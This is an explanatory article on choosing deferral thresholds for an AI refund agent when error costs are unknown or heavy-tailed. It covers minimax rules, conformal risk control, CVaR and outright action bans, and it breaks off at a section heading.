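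The change is cautious. The FDA describes the guidance as non-binding in its notice of the draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies must still justify their priors and success criteria and evaluate in advance how the design would perform, often by simulation. A contributor to Gelman's statistics blog, signing as Witold, welcomes the option of weighing the consequences of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but notes that the draft gives it only one, very general paragraph. The industry group BIO has asked the FDA to clarify when it expects companies to meet a traditional type I error rate, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA thus keeps the error rate as a standard requirement but allows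 companies to negotiate exceptions.

### Neyman–Pearson classification

Machine-learning researchers have adapted the Neyman–Pearson approach to classifiers. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) compares it with cost-sensitive learning, which minimises the total cost of both types of error. Neyman–Pearson classification instead minimises the type II error rate while keeping the type I error rate below a cap.

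Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay at most 5 percent of the refund requests that it should refuse. The agent scores each request, giving higher scores to customers who seem more likely to be owed money, and pays when the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the shop collects past requests that it knows were unjustified, leaves them out of the agent's training, and sorts them by score. The threshold is one of these scores, say the kth lowest of n, which statisticians call an order statistic.

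With 100 unjustified requests, the obvious choice is the 95th score, because 5 percent of the sample lies above it. But the true type I error rate would then be above 5 percent with a probability of 62 percent. It is above the cap α exactly when the kth score is too low, which means that at least k of the n scores fall below the level that a share 1 − α of all unjustified requests fall below. For continuous scores, the probability of this is

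Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ.

The shop chooses the smallest k for which this probability is acceptably low. With 100 unjustified requests, k has to be 99 to keep the probability at or below 5 percent, so only one of those requests may score above the threshold. With 1,000 unjustified requests, 38 may. The method works with many kinds of classifier, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. Feng and colleagues credit it to 2018 work by Tong, Feng and Li.

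The cap also holds if unjustified requests become more common, provided that the new ones resemble the old ones. The type I error rate is calculated only from unjustified requests, so it doesn't depend on how common they are, but selective risk would rise.

One of Feng and colleagues' two objections to cost-sensitive learning is that it gives no guarantee about the type I error rate. But a designer can also test a cost-based threshold on held-out data, as with the refund agent's cutoff of 0.05.

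They also object that assigning the costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that experts usually can't provide them. One workaround they mention sets the cost of an error to 1 for the common class and to the ratio of the class sizes for the rare class. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, missing a patient would then count as much as 999 false alarms. This cost depends only on how rare the disease is, so missing a rare rash would get a higher cost than missing a common cancer.

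The costs are hard to find, but a cap implies an exchange rate between the errors just as a target error rate does, so the Lindley–Savage argument applies here too. Suppose that tumours are equally common at two hospitals, that both cap the share of missed tumours at 5 percent, and that their scanners differ in accuracy as much as the laboratory's small and large experiments did. The hospital with the weaker scanner then accepts about 15 times as many extra false alarms as the other hospital to avoid one more missed tumour.

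## How can a threshold be set when the costs are unknown?

Designers who don't know the exact cost of an error often know something about it, and the available methods depend on what they know. The refund shop may be able to put a probability on each possible cost, or it may only be able to name a lowest and a highest figure. It may also be unable to justify any highest figure, for instance because one wrong refund might attract an unknown number of fraudsters.

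It is convenient here to count costs in deferrals, so that D is 1 and stands for the clerk's 5 dollars.

### When each possible cost has a probability

Suppose the shop thinks that a wrong refund is equally likely to cost 10 or 100 times as much as a deferral, which is 50 or 500 dollars. Settling a request then has an expected cost of r(x) × 𝔼[L], where 𝔼[L] is the mean of the possible error costs, and deferring it has an expected cost of 𝔼[D]. The agent should defer when

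r(x) > 𝔼[D]/𝔼[L].

The mean of 10 and 100 is 55, so the cutoff is 1/55, or about 0.018.

If D is known and L is not, Chow's cutoff should be calculated from the average of L. Averaging the cutoffs for each possible L, which gives 𝔼[D/L], always produces too high a result. The shop's two cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.01, and their average is 0.055. At that cutoff its expected cost is 5.70 dollars a request, compared with 4.77 dollars at 0.018, the cutoff based on the average L, and 5 dollars for deferring everything. The averaged cutoff is too lenient because it gives both cutoffs equal weight, although wrong refunds do ten times as much damage at the higher value of L. A committee makes this mistake when each member proposes a cutoff and the chair takes the mean. The members should average their estimates of L instead. If only D is uncertain, the two calculations agree.

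The formula assumes that the costs don't depend on the case. If the agent makes most of its errors on expensive orders, the average cost of an error over all orders is too low, and the shop should use the expected cost for the order in question. The mean may also depend largely on rare, very large losses, which makes it hard to estimate.

### When there is only a range

Suppose that L could be anywhere from 10 to 100 and the shop has no idea which values are more likely. A request with a risk below 0.01 is worth settling even if L is 100, and one with a risk above 0.10 is worth deferring even if L is 10. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 0.20, the shop can decide 55 percent of requests from the range alone.

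For the rest, the shop could choose the cutoff whose worst-case cost is lowest, a criterion called minimax cost. At any cutoff the cost is highest when L is 100, so the shop should act as if L were 100 and use a cutoff of 0.01. The agent then settles only 5 percent of requests.

Minimax regret compares each cutoff with the one the shop would have chosen if it had known L. At a cutoff of t, the agent settles a share 5t of the requests, with an average risk of t/2, so the cost per request is

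2.5Lt² + 1 − 5t.

The lowest possible cost is 1 − 2.5/L, at t = 1/L. Subtracting this gives the regret:

2.5L(t − 1/L)².

For any cutoff, the regret is largest at one end of the range of L. Raising the cutoff from 0.01 towards 0.10 increases the regret at L = 100 and reduces it at L = 10, so the largest regret is as small as possible when the two are equal:

√10 × (1/10 − t) = √100 × (t − 1/100).

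The solution is t = 1/√(10 × 100), or about 0.032, the geometric mean of the two extreme cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Coverage | Cost if L = 10 | Cost if L = 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always defer) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 (minimax cost) | 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.032 (minimax regret) | 16% | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 (best if L = 10) | 50% | 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.0 |

The largest regret is about $0.58 a request at a cutoff of 0.032, $1.01 at 0.01 and $10.13 at 0.10. Assuming the lowest error cost therefore risks much more regret than assuming the highest. But the minimax cost cutoff is hardly better than switching the agent off, since it saves at most 5 percent of the cost of deferring every request.

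A cutoff chosen by minimax regret can leave the shop worse off than having no agent. If L turns out to be 100, a cutoff of 0.032 costs the shop 9 percent more than deferring everything. The agent saves money only if the cutoff t is below 2/L, so a shop that must be sure the agent won't lose it money needs a cutoff below 0.02. Minimax regret suits a shop that considers a dollar of wasted clerk time as bad as a dollar of wrong refunds.

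Both cutoffs depend on the upper end of the range. If the shop raises it from 100 to 200, the minimax cost cutoff halves to 0.005 and the minimax regret cutoff falls to 0.022. If there is no upper limit, both cutoffs go to zero and the agent defers every request that carries any risk.

Both criteria also depend on which of the two costs is uncertain, so a range for the cost ratio is not enough to set the cutoff. Suppose that a wrong refund is known to cost 100 dollars but a deferral could cost between 1 and 10 dollars. The ratio L/D again lies between 10 and 100. The worst case is now a 10-dollar deferral, so minimax cost gives a cutoff of 0.10 instead of 0.01. Minimax regret gives 0.055, halfway between the extreme cutoffs.

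### What depends on the spread of risks

The expected-cost cutoff of 0.018 and the minimax cost cutoff of 0.01 would be the same for any mix of requests. The minimax regret cutoff of 0.032 and all the regrets in the table depend on the even spread of risks from 0 to 0.20. If half of the requests were error-free, as after the parcel scans, this cutoff would stay at 0.032 and the regrets would halve. If the safest fifth of the original requests were removed, it would rise to about 0.045. A shop that uses minimax regret therefore has to recalculate its cutoff when the mix changes, as it would with a target error rate.

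The answer also changes if the shop applies minimax regret to one request at a time. Settling a request of risk r has a regret of up to 100r − 1, and deferring it has a regret of up to 1 − 10r. These are equal at r = 2/110, or about 0.018. If the shop uses that cutoff for all requests, its largest regret is 0.17, compared with 0.12 for a cutoff of 0.032. Comparing whole policies makes more sense because L, though unknown, is the same for every request.

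Recent research on regret and abstention mostly assumes the costs are known and deals with uncertainty in the predictions. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) applies minimax regret to each case where the data leave open which label is better, and abstains if abstaining has the smallest worst-case regret. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) uses "regret" for the extra loss that comes from having too little training data. Its system abstains when this regret exceeds a rejection cost, which the designer must supply. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) is closer to the shop's calculation. For each prediction method separately, it compares the maximum regret of different thresholds on a predicted probability.

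### A list of cost estimates

Sometimes the designer has several complete sets of costs, perhaps because experts disagree or the system will work in several places. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) represent each set by a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each kind of error. They look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total cost across the matrices.

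One matrix dominates another if its costs are at least as high for both kinds of error. The first step is to delete every dominated matrix. If one matrix dominates all the rest, it alone determines the answer, as at the refund desk when D is 1 and L could be 10 or 100. The problem is harder when one expert thinks wrong refunds are worse and another thinks wrong refusals are.

As a classifier trades one kind of error for the other, its total cost under each cost matrix follows a curve that falls and then rises. The worst-case cost at any point is the highest of these curves, and it is lowest either at the bottom of one curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one. Wang and Tang therefore only have to solve the problem for each matrix and each pair of matrices, which for 20 matrices means 20 single problems and 190 pairs.

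They tested this on ten public datasets, with sets of 3 to 20 randomly generated matrices. In almost every test, including the pairs gave a lower worst-case cost than choosing the best of the single-matrix classifiers. On one set of German credit records with three matrices, the cost on test data fell from 664 to 567. They acknowledge that some advantage was to be expected, because their method considers all the single-matrix classifiers as well as others. The method has no reject option, and a designer who has a range of costs must first turn it into a finite list.

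### Capping deferrals instead of pricing them

A shop that can't price deferrals can cap them instead, which amounts to setting a minimum coverage. Pietraszek (2005) calls this the bounded-abstention model in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*. If 200 requests arrive each day and the clerk can process 50, the agent should defer the riskiest quarter. The cutoff is then 0.15 for any value of L, provided that all errors cost the same.

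If wrong refunds and wrong refusals have different costs, the shop also needs the ratio of those costs. Pietraszek's method then searches the ROC curve for the two thresholds with the lowest error cost per classified case. Tortorella's ROC method, by contrast, needs the costs of errors, deferrals and correct decisions.

Pietraszek's experiment used 15 public datasets, four caps between 10 and 50 percent and three cost ratios. In 179 of the 180 combinations, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower cost per classified case than the best classifier without a reject option. This comparison left out the cost of deferrals, so it shows that the scores could be used to identify difficult cases but not that deferring them was worth the cost. In 152 of a separate 180 runs that included a cost for each deferral, the abstaining classifier was significantly better.

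The experiment also suggests that a cap on deferrals is easier to meet than a cost target. The mean relative deviation from the requested share of deferrals was 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 19. When Pietraszek instead requested a reduction in cost, the mean deviation was 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 118.

A single cap on deferrals can affect one class much more than the other. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested Pietraszek's method on abalone data in which only 335 of 4,177 cases were positive. With an overall cap of 30 percent and equal error costs, the classifier deferred 73 percent of the positive cases and 27 percent of the negative ones. It correctly classified only 26 percent of the remaining positive cases. Their own method, BA2, sets a separate cap for each class. With both caps at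 30 percent, it deferred 28 and 29 percent of the two classes and correctly classified 83 percent of the remaining positive cases. Part of this difference in accuracy came from assuming equal costs, since Pietraszek's method got 73 percent right when a missed positive counted twice as much as a false alarm.

BA2 doesn't need to know the costs. It maximises the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the scores separate the classes, within the two caps. Guan and colleagues compared its total cost with that of a rival method. On German credit data, under one way of generating random costs, BA2 had a lower total cost for 597 of 1,000 sets of costs and a higher one for 305. But they took the caps from the rival method's deferral rates, which had been calculated from the costs, so the test doesn't show how somebody who doesn't know the costs would find suitable caps.

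*MOBA* (Guan, 2019) postpones the choice of thresholds. Within a cap for each class, an evolutionary algorithm produces 20 pairs of thresholds, none of which is better than another on both error rates. The operator picks a pair once the costs are known or somebody has chosen a performance measure, and can switch pairs if the costs change. On the diabetes records that Tortorella had used, MOBA had a lower cost than Tortorella's method for 459 of 1,000 random sets of costs and a higher cost for 443. Its advantage was larger on several other datasets, but Guan again took the caps from the cost-based method.

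Choosing a pair by a performance measure can imply a ratio between the costs of the two errors without anyone having decided that the ratio is right. Guan suggests picking the pair with the largest area under the curve, calculated as the average of the two classes' accuracies. In one dataset with 35 positive and 301 negative cases, this makes a missed positive count about 8.6 times as much as a false alarm, if the agent defers the same share of each class.

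| Method | What it needs to know about errors | What it needs to know about deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Mean cost | Mean cost |
| Minimax cost | Highest cost | Highest cost |
| Minimax regret | Range of costs and spread of risks | Range of costs |
| Wang and Tang | Finite list of cost matrices | Nothing, as there is no reject option |
| Tortorella | Costs of both errors and of correct decisions | Cost |
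| Pietraszek, bounded abstention | Ratio of the two error costs | Cap |
| BA2 | Nothing | Cap for each class |
| MOBA | Nothing until the final choice | Cap for each class |

### Deferral costs that rise with the queue

D also includes the cost of the customer's wait, which depends on how many requests the agent has already deferred. Suppose the clerk takes ten minutes per request and every ten minutes of waiting costs the shop 20 cents in goodwill. A request that joins the queue behind 24 others takes 250 minutes to resolve. The wait adds 5 dollars to the 5 dollars for the clerk's time, so D doubles and the cutoff rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The true cutoff is higher, because the request also delays everyone who joins before the queue clears.

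*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the full marginal cost of deferral for a language model that passes questions to human experts. This is the price of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The system should defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds this marginal cost, which is Chow's rule with a D that changes from moment to moment.

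In the experiments by Saketos and colleagues, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a question in 35 percent of rounds. In the last round, when no more questions will arrive, these figures imply a cutoff of 0.31 with an empty queue and 0.91 with seven questions waiting. In earlier rounds, the cutoff with an empty queue is at least 0.31. A designer who used one average value of D would defer too little in quiet periods and too much in busy ones. Saketos and colleagues report that ignoring the queue generally led to much worse results whenever the experts could fall behind.

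*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes the same problem in content moderation, where posts wait in a queue for human reviewers whose number fluctuates.

Deferrals also provide evidence about the model's accuracy, a benefit that is easy to leave out of D. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few early mistakes go unnoticed and the system overestimates the model's accuracy on a certain kind of answer, it stops deferring those answers and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with pessimistic estimates of accuracy and defers more often at first. This solves the problem of unknown accuracy, but the designer still has to supply the costs of errors, reviews and waiting. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always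 right.

### When a cap is better founded than a price

Shekhar and colleagues recommend capping the number of deferrals when their cost is unclear. This works best when the number of reviewers is fixed for the period. The operator can then get the cap, the only number the method requires, from the staff rota, and can count deferrals to check that the agent keeps to it. Shekhar and colleagues use labelled cases to estimate the probabilities, then unlabelled ones to set the abstention threshold. The shop could likewise use a large number of past requests that nobody has checked to find the threshold that meets its cap.

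If the shop can buy review by the hour, setting a price per review is better than capping the number of reviews. Once the cap was reached, the agent couldn't defer a request even if the expected loss was far above the 5 dollars that the clerk's review costs. On an easy day, the agent could still fill the clerk's quota with requests that carry almost no risk.

Even a rough range for L can show whether the cap is too low. If a wrong refund costs between 50 and 500 dollars, one more deferral at a cutoff of 0.15 saves between 7.50 and 75 dollars. The shop should therefore pay for more clerk time at 5 dollars a request, whatever the true cost within that range. The answer becomes uncertain only when the cutoff falls to 0.10 and half of the requests go to the clerk.

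### When to find out the costs first

Before choosing a cutoff, the shop could also investigate what wrong refunds cost, from its accounts or by asking people. The most it could gain is the regret it would avoid, which at a cutoff of 0.032 is at most 58 cents a request. For 1,000 requests, an investigation that costs more than about 580 dollars can't pay for itself.

If the shop can assign probabilities to the possible values of L, it can calculate the expected gain from learning L. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 100. Without further information, the best cutoff costs 4.77 dollars a request. If the shop learned L first, it would pay 3.75 dollars a request when L is 10 and 4.88 when L is 100, or 4.31 on average. Knowing L is worth the difference, about 46 cents a request. At 1,000 requests a month, a 2,000-dollar investigation that determined L would pay for itself in a little over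 four months. At 50 requests a month, it would take more than seven years, so the shop should use 0.018 without investigating.

A cautious cutoff makes the cost of errors slower to learn from experience, because the agent makes fewer of them. In 4,000 requests, it makes about one error at a cutoff of 0.01, about ten at 0.032, and 100 at 0.10. The shop can estimate the cost more cheaply from clerks' past mistakes, if those resemble the agent's.

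The same reasoning applies to gathering information about the error rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a limited budget for checking its own recent decisions. It checks more of them when the incoming cases start to look different or when its upper bound on the error rate is too loose to be useful. If the bound exceeds a target, the system abstains or hands cases over, and may then retrain the model or return to an earlier version. In tests on three streams of changing data, it almost never operated above the target error rate without handing over, at moderate cost. The designer has to state the target and the cost of each response in advance, so the checks reduce uncertainty about the error rate but not about the cost of an error.

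## What changes when a few errors cost far more than the rest?

A shop that estimates the cost of a wrong refund from its past errors can miss the rare, most expensive ones. Suppose that 9,999 wrong refunds in 10,000 cost 100 dollars each, and the remaining one reveals a loophole through which fraudsters take 10 million dollars. The average error then costs about 1,100 dollars, of which 1,000 comes from that one refund. If a deferral still costs 5 dollars, Chow's cutoff should be 5/1,100, or about 0.0045. The agent would settle only 2.3 percent of requests and save the shop six cents a request compared with deferring everything.

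The shop has to estimate the average from its records, say of 1,000 wrong refunds.

| Catastrophes among 1,000 recorded errors | Probability | Estimated average cost (dollars) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100 | 0.05 |
| One | 9% | 10,100 | 0.0005 |
| True average | – | 1,100 | 0.0045 |

The estimate is either much too low or much too high. If it is too low, which is likelier, the shop uses a cutoff of 0.05 and expects to pay 4.38 dollars a request, but the true average is 10.63 dollars, more than twice the cost of deferring everything. The extra cost may not show up in the accounts for years, because at this cutoff the agent causes a catastrophe only once in about 1.6 million requests. The shop would need about 30,000 errors, or 4.8 million requests, to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one catastrophe.

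A target error rate counts all errors equally, so the 5 percent target gives a cutoff of 0.10 whether the rare error costs 100 dollars or 10 million. At that cutoff, the agent costs the shop 30 dollars a request with the catastrophes included, six times as much as deferring everything. More calibration data would make the shop more certain of the error rate but would provide no information about this cost.

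### When the average loss is infinite

Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large values account for much of the average or make it infinite. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)ᵃ,

where m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. The average is am/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table assumes that the smallest loss is 50 dollars and a deferral costs 5.

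| Exponent a | Median loss (dollars) | Average loss (dollars) | Chow's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 150 | 0.033 |
| 1.1 | 94 | 550 | 0.009 |
| 1.05 | 97 | 1,050 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 100 | Infinite | 0 |

The median hardly changes, so the shop couldn't tell from its typical losses which row it was in. When a is 1, losses between 100 and 1,000 dollars contribute 115 dollars to the average. Losses between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also contribute 115 dollars, as does every further tenfold range. The sum grows without limit, so even a request with a one-in-a-million risk has an infinite expected cost, and the agent should defer any request that carries risk.

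The average loss in the shop's records would still be finite, since the records contain finitely many losses. But the average would tend to rise as the records grew, so the estimated cutoff would keep drifting towards zero.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Investors have long used measures that describe the bad end of a distribution separately. The value at risk (VaR) at the 99 percent level is the smallest amount that at least 99 percent of losses don't exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at that level is the average of the worst 1 percent. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate both together. In the usual form of their formula, for a loss X and a level q,

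CVaR = min over z of { z + 𝔼[max(X − z, 0)]/(1 − q) }.

The lowest z that gives the minimum is the VaR.

In an example with ten equally likely losses, six are 0 dollars, two are 100, one is 200 and one is 5,000. Eight of the ten are at most 100 dollars, so the VaR at the 80 percent level is 100. The CVaR is the average of the worst two, which is 2,600. The formula gives the same CVaR. At z = 100, the excesses are 100 and 4,900, their average over all ten cases is 500, and 100 + 500/0.2 is 2,600.

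If the worst loss were 50,000 dollars instead of 5,000, the VaR would still be 100, but the CVaR would rise to 25,100. Similarly, the wrong refunds have a VaR of 100 dollars at every level up to 99.99 percent, but their CVaR at the 99 percent level is about 100,000.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, add that CVaR is coherent, which means, among other things, that the combined risk of two activities never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. VaR can break this rule. Suppose each of two agents independently has a 4 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars in a month. At the 95 percent level, each has a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one of them loses the money is 7.8 percent, so their joint VaR is 1,000 dollars. A company could therefore meet a VaR limit on paper by splitting one agent's work between two.

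CVaR is itself an average, so it has the same difficulty as other averages. If the mean loss is infinite, CVaR is infinite at every level.

### Calibrating a threshold to the tail

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) calibrates thresholds to VaR or CVaR instead of the average loss. The method sorts the losses in a calibration set and, for each one, computes a lower bound on the share of all cases whose loss is no higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true VaR and CVaR are no higher than those of the worst distribution these bounds allow. To compare several thresholds, the method divides δ by the number of thresholds.

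Putting an upper bound on value at risk (VaR) takes as many cases as certifying an error rate when no errors are observed. The highest of 299 losses is an upper bound on the 99 percent VaR with 95 percent confidence. The 99.99 percent VaR requires 29,956 losses for the same confidence.

For CVaR, the designer must also state the largest possible loss. A small share of cases could always lie above the highest loss in the sample, and the method has to count those cases at the maximum. With 1,000 recorded errors, that share could be 0.3 percent. If the maximum is 10 million dollars, the upper bound on the 99 percent CVaR is at least 3 million dollars, 30 times the true value. Snell and colleagues allow an infinite maximum, but that makes the bound on CVaR infinite too.

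The bounds are loose even when losses lie between 0 and 1. In a test on photographs, Snell and colleagues could guarantee an average loss of at most 0.055 when the actual average was 0.048. Their best guarantee for CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207. Choosing the threshold by CVaR instead of the average lowered the guaranteed CVaR only from 0.472 to 0.453 and raised the guaranteed average from 0.088 to 0.107.

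*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies tail criteria to abstention. A language model drafts several replies to each prompt, and a program scores them for toxicity. The system discards every draft whose score reaches a threshold, and declines to answer if none is left. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using prompts whose drafts people have rated, so that the CVaR of the human ratings stays within a limit. They prefer CVaR to a quantile because a quantile doesn't reflect how extreme the values beyond it are. Their method adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated CVaR, but this margin is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity.

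That approximation can fail in small samples. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that with 200 calibration cases, the method of Chen and colleagues kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84 percent of 1,000 trials, below the intended rate. The bounds from Snell and colleagues held in every trial but were very conservative. On photographs containing several objects, the achieved CVaR differed from the limit by 0.325 on average.

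Shi and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.082 with a method that still has a finite-sample guarantee. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into intervals, and every way in which a batch of new losses could be distributed among these intervals is equally likely. The method treats each new loss as if it were at the top of its interval, calculates the CVaR for each possible distribution, and uses a value that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the results don't exceed. In the photograph test, the system then met the limit on missed objects while naming 3.3 objects per picture instead of 6.8.

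But losses above the highest calibration loss still count as the maximum possible loss. With 200 calibration cases, this applies to one new case in 201 on average. The effect is harmless if the maximum is 1, but if the maximum is 10 million dollars, it adds almost 50,000 dollars to the average loss per case, before any division by the size of the tail.

### Why a guarantee needs a largest loss

Conformal risk control has the same limitation, because it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, to the calibration set. Suppose the shop wants an average loss of at most 50 dollars a request and knows that no error can cost more than 10 million. Even if no calibration case caused any loss, the condition requires

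10,000,000/(n + 1) ≤ 50,

so the shop needs about 200,000 cases. With a limit of 5 dollars, the cost of a deferral, it needs 2 million.

This difficulty is partly inherent in the problem, because a catastrophe once in 200,000 requests would use up the 50-dollar limit by itself, and a much shorter record can't show that catastrophes are rarer than that. *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, by Xu and colleagues, limits the loss among accepted cases. It scales losses to lie between 0 and 1 and also requires a minimum record, of about 1/α accepted calibration cases, where α is the limit on the scaled loss. The 50-dollar limit becomes 0.000005 on that scale, so the shop would need 200,000 accepted cases, or 800,000 requests at 25 percent coverage.

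Even with just enough cases, the threshold may not be useful. Under some further conditions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss under their rule is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which limits how overcautious the rule can be. With 200,000 cases, this lower bound is minus 50 dollars, so the agent could still end up doing nothing. The shop would need 800,000 cases to guarantee that it uses at least half of its 50-dollar limit. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* gives a rule that uses some of the allowed risk the standard rule leaves unused, but it also assumes bounded losses.

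*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR. The method fixes z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula using separate data, replaces each loss X with z + max(X − z, 0)/(1 − q), and applies the ordinary procedure to the result. This works because the new loss rises and falls with the old one, and any fixed z gives an upper bound on CVaR. At the 99 percent level, however, dividing by 1 − q multiplies the largest loss by 100, so a 50-dollar limit on CVaR would require 20 million loss-free cases.

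### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these calculations assume that the shop learns the outcome of every calibration case. In practice, it may learn whether a refund was justified only when a clerk checks, and the unchecked cases may be the worst ones.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind can't solve this. Suppose each case has a label of 0 or 1, but only a quarter of the labels are known, and half of those are 0. One model always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and each error costs 1. Both models are wrong on half the known cases, so their records are identical. If all the hidden labels are 0, the average loss over the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If all the hidden labels are 1, these losses are reversed.

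To narrow the range, the designer has to state how much the hidden cases might differ from the observed ones. Mansouri limits the ratio between an outcome's odds in hidden cases and its odds in observed cases that look the same. If the observed probability is 0.5 and the limit is 2, the hidden probability must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Mansouri then calculates the highest and lowest CVaR that fit the data and the limit, and proves that every value in between fits too. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the reported interval from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

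Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes can change which model looks safer. Mansouri used 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. A model trained to give extra weight to defaults had the lowest CVaR of the three models on these loans, 0.661 at the 95 percent level. Its estimated CVaR for all applicants was 0.813, the highest of the three. This change appeared even under the assumption that hidden and observed outcomes were alike for applicants with the same recorded traits. The estimates for all applicants are shaky because nobody in the data with a recorded credit score below 660 received a loan.

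Checking some of the hidden cases helps if the shop chooses them well. Mansouri ranks them by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the large losses, divided by the cost of finding out. In a test with loans whose outcomes were known but masked, revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16 percent for random checks. The method works only for outcomes with two possible values and losses with a known maximum, so the shop can't use it to estimate how large the unseen catastrophes might be.

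### Capping the loss

The simplest response to a heavy tail is to cap losses, counting any loss above a chosen maximum as equal to that maximum. A shop worth 1 million dollars can't lose more than that, so it might count the 10-million-dollar catastrophe as 1 million. The average cost of an error then falls from 1,100 to 200 dollars, and the cutoff rises to 0.025. A cap also makes the average finite under any Pareto distribution and provides the upper bound B that conformal methods need.

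The objection to the cap is that somebody else bears the rest of the loss. If the fraudsters take 10 million dollars and the shop goes bankrupt after losing 1 million, its bank or its suppliers lose the other 9 million. The cap therefore reflects the shop's own interests but understates the total harm. Insurance would bring the shop's cost closer to that total. An insurer that covers everything above 1 million dollars has to charge at least 900 dollars per expected error, which brings the shop's cost back to 1,100 dollars. The insurer can't observe the rare, very large losses much better than the shop can, but it can pool the records of many shops.

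If no balance sheet or contract sets the cap, the designer has to pick one, and the choice largely determines the cutoff. Counting the catastrophe as 100,000 dollars gives a cutoff of 0.045, and counting it in full gives 0.0045.

### Weighting the tail

A designer can instead keep the full losses and give the worst ones extra weight, for example by minimising CVaR. But an agent that can defer would then defer every request. Deferring always costs 5 dollars, so its CVaR is also 5 dollars. Any policy that lets the agent make errors has a higher CVaR at the 99 percent level, even if every error costs only 100 dollars. Mansouri's loan data contain a similar case. A forecast of 50 percent for every borrower has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so its CVaR is far lower than that of the fitted models. But its average error is nearly twice theirs, and it is useless for choosing borrowers.

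A limit on CVaR works better. Suppose the shop requires the worst 1 percent of requests to cost no more than 50 dollars on average, and lets the agent settle as many requests as it can within that limit. If every error costs 100 dollars, the cutoff is 0.044. With the rare catastrophes it is 0.013, so the limit takes severity into account, which a target error rate does not. But if the shop's records contain no catastrophes, it will calculate 0.044 and be no safer than before. A designer can also combine a CVaR limit with a cost-based rule.

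### Barring some actions outright

Suppose all the catastrophes begin with requests to send a refund to a new bank account. Such requests make up 2 percent of the total and have the same spread of risks as the rest. The shop can forbid the agent to settle them and use the old cutoff of 0.05 for everything else. The average cost is then 4.39 dollars a request, compared with 4.94 dollars for a single cutoff of 0.0045. The shop doesn't need to estimate how often catastrophes happen or what they cost to use this ban, and the ban works even if their average cost is infinite.

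Deferring every new-account request also loses almost nothing compared with the ideal rule. An error on one of these requests costs about 50,000 dollars on average, so Chow's rule would set a cutoff of 0.0001 and defer nearly all of them. Bans lose little when few actions are dangerous, which may often be the case. Anthropic rated only 0.8 percent of the tool calls it sampled as irreversible.

A ban that actually limits losses also makes statistical guarantees practical. If no error can cost more than 480 dollars, nine loss-free cases are enough to meet the condition for a 50-dollar limit on the average loss. Without that cap, the condition requires 200,000 such cases. Yeh and colleagues let the largest possible loss depend on how aggressive the system's setting is, which would allow restrictions that apply only at some settings.

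The main weakness is that somebody has to identify the dangerous actions beforehand. A ban on refunds above 480 dollars would not stop fraudsters from taking 10 million dollars in 100,000 refunds of 100 dollars each. To prevent this, the shop needs a limit on total refunds, such as 10,000 dollars a day, which the payment system enforces whatever the agent decides. An agent that can run arbitrary commands is harder to restrict, because it can often produce the same effect in several ways.

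A ban also forbids an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster as firmly as one with a one-in-ten chance, and it applies even when waiting is more dangerous than acting. For example, if a security agent may never disconnect a server, an attacker can keep copying data until a person arrives.

### Estimating severity separately

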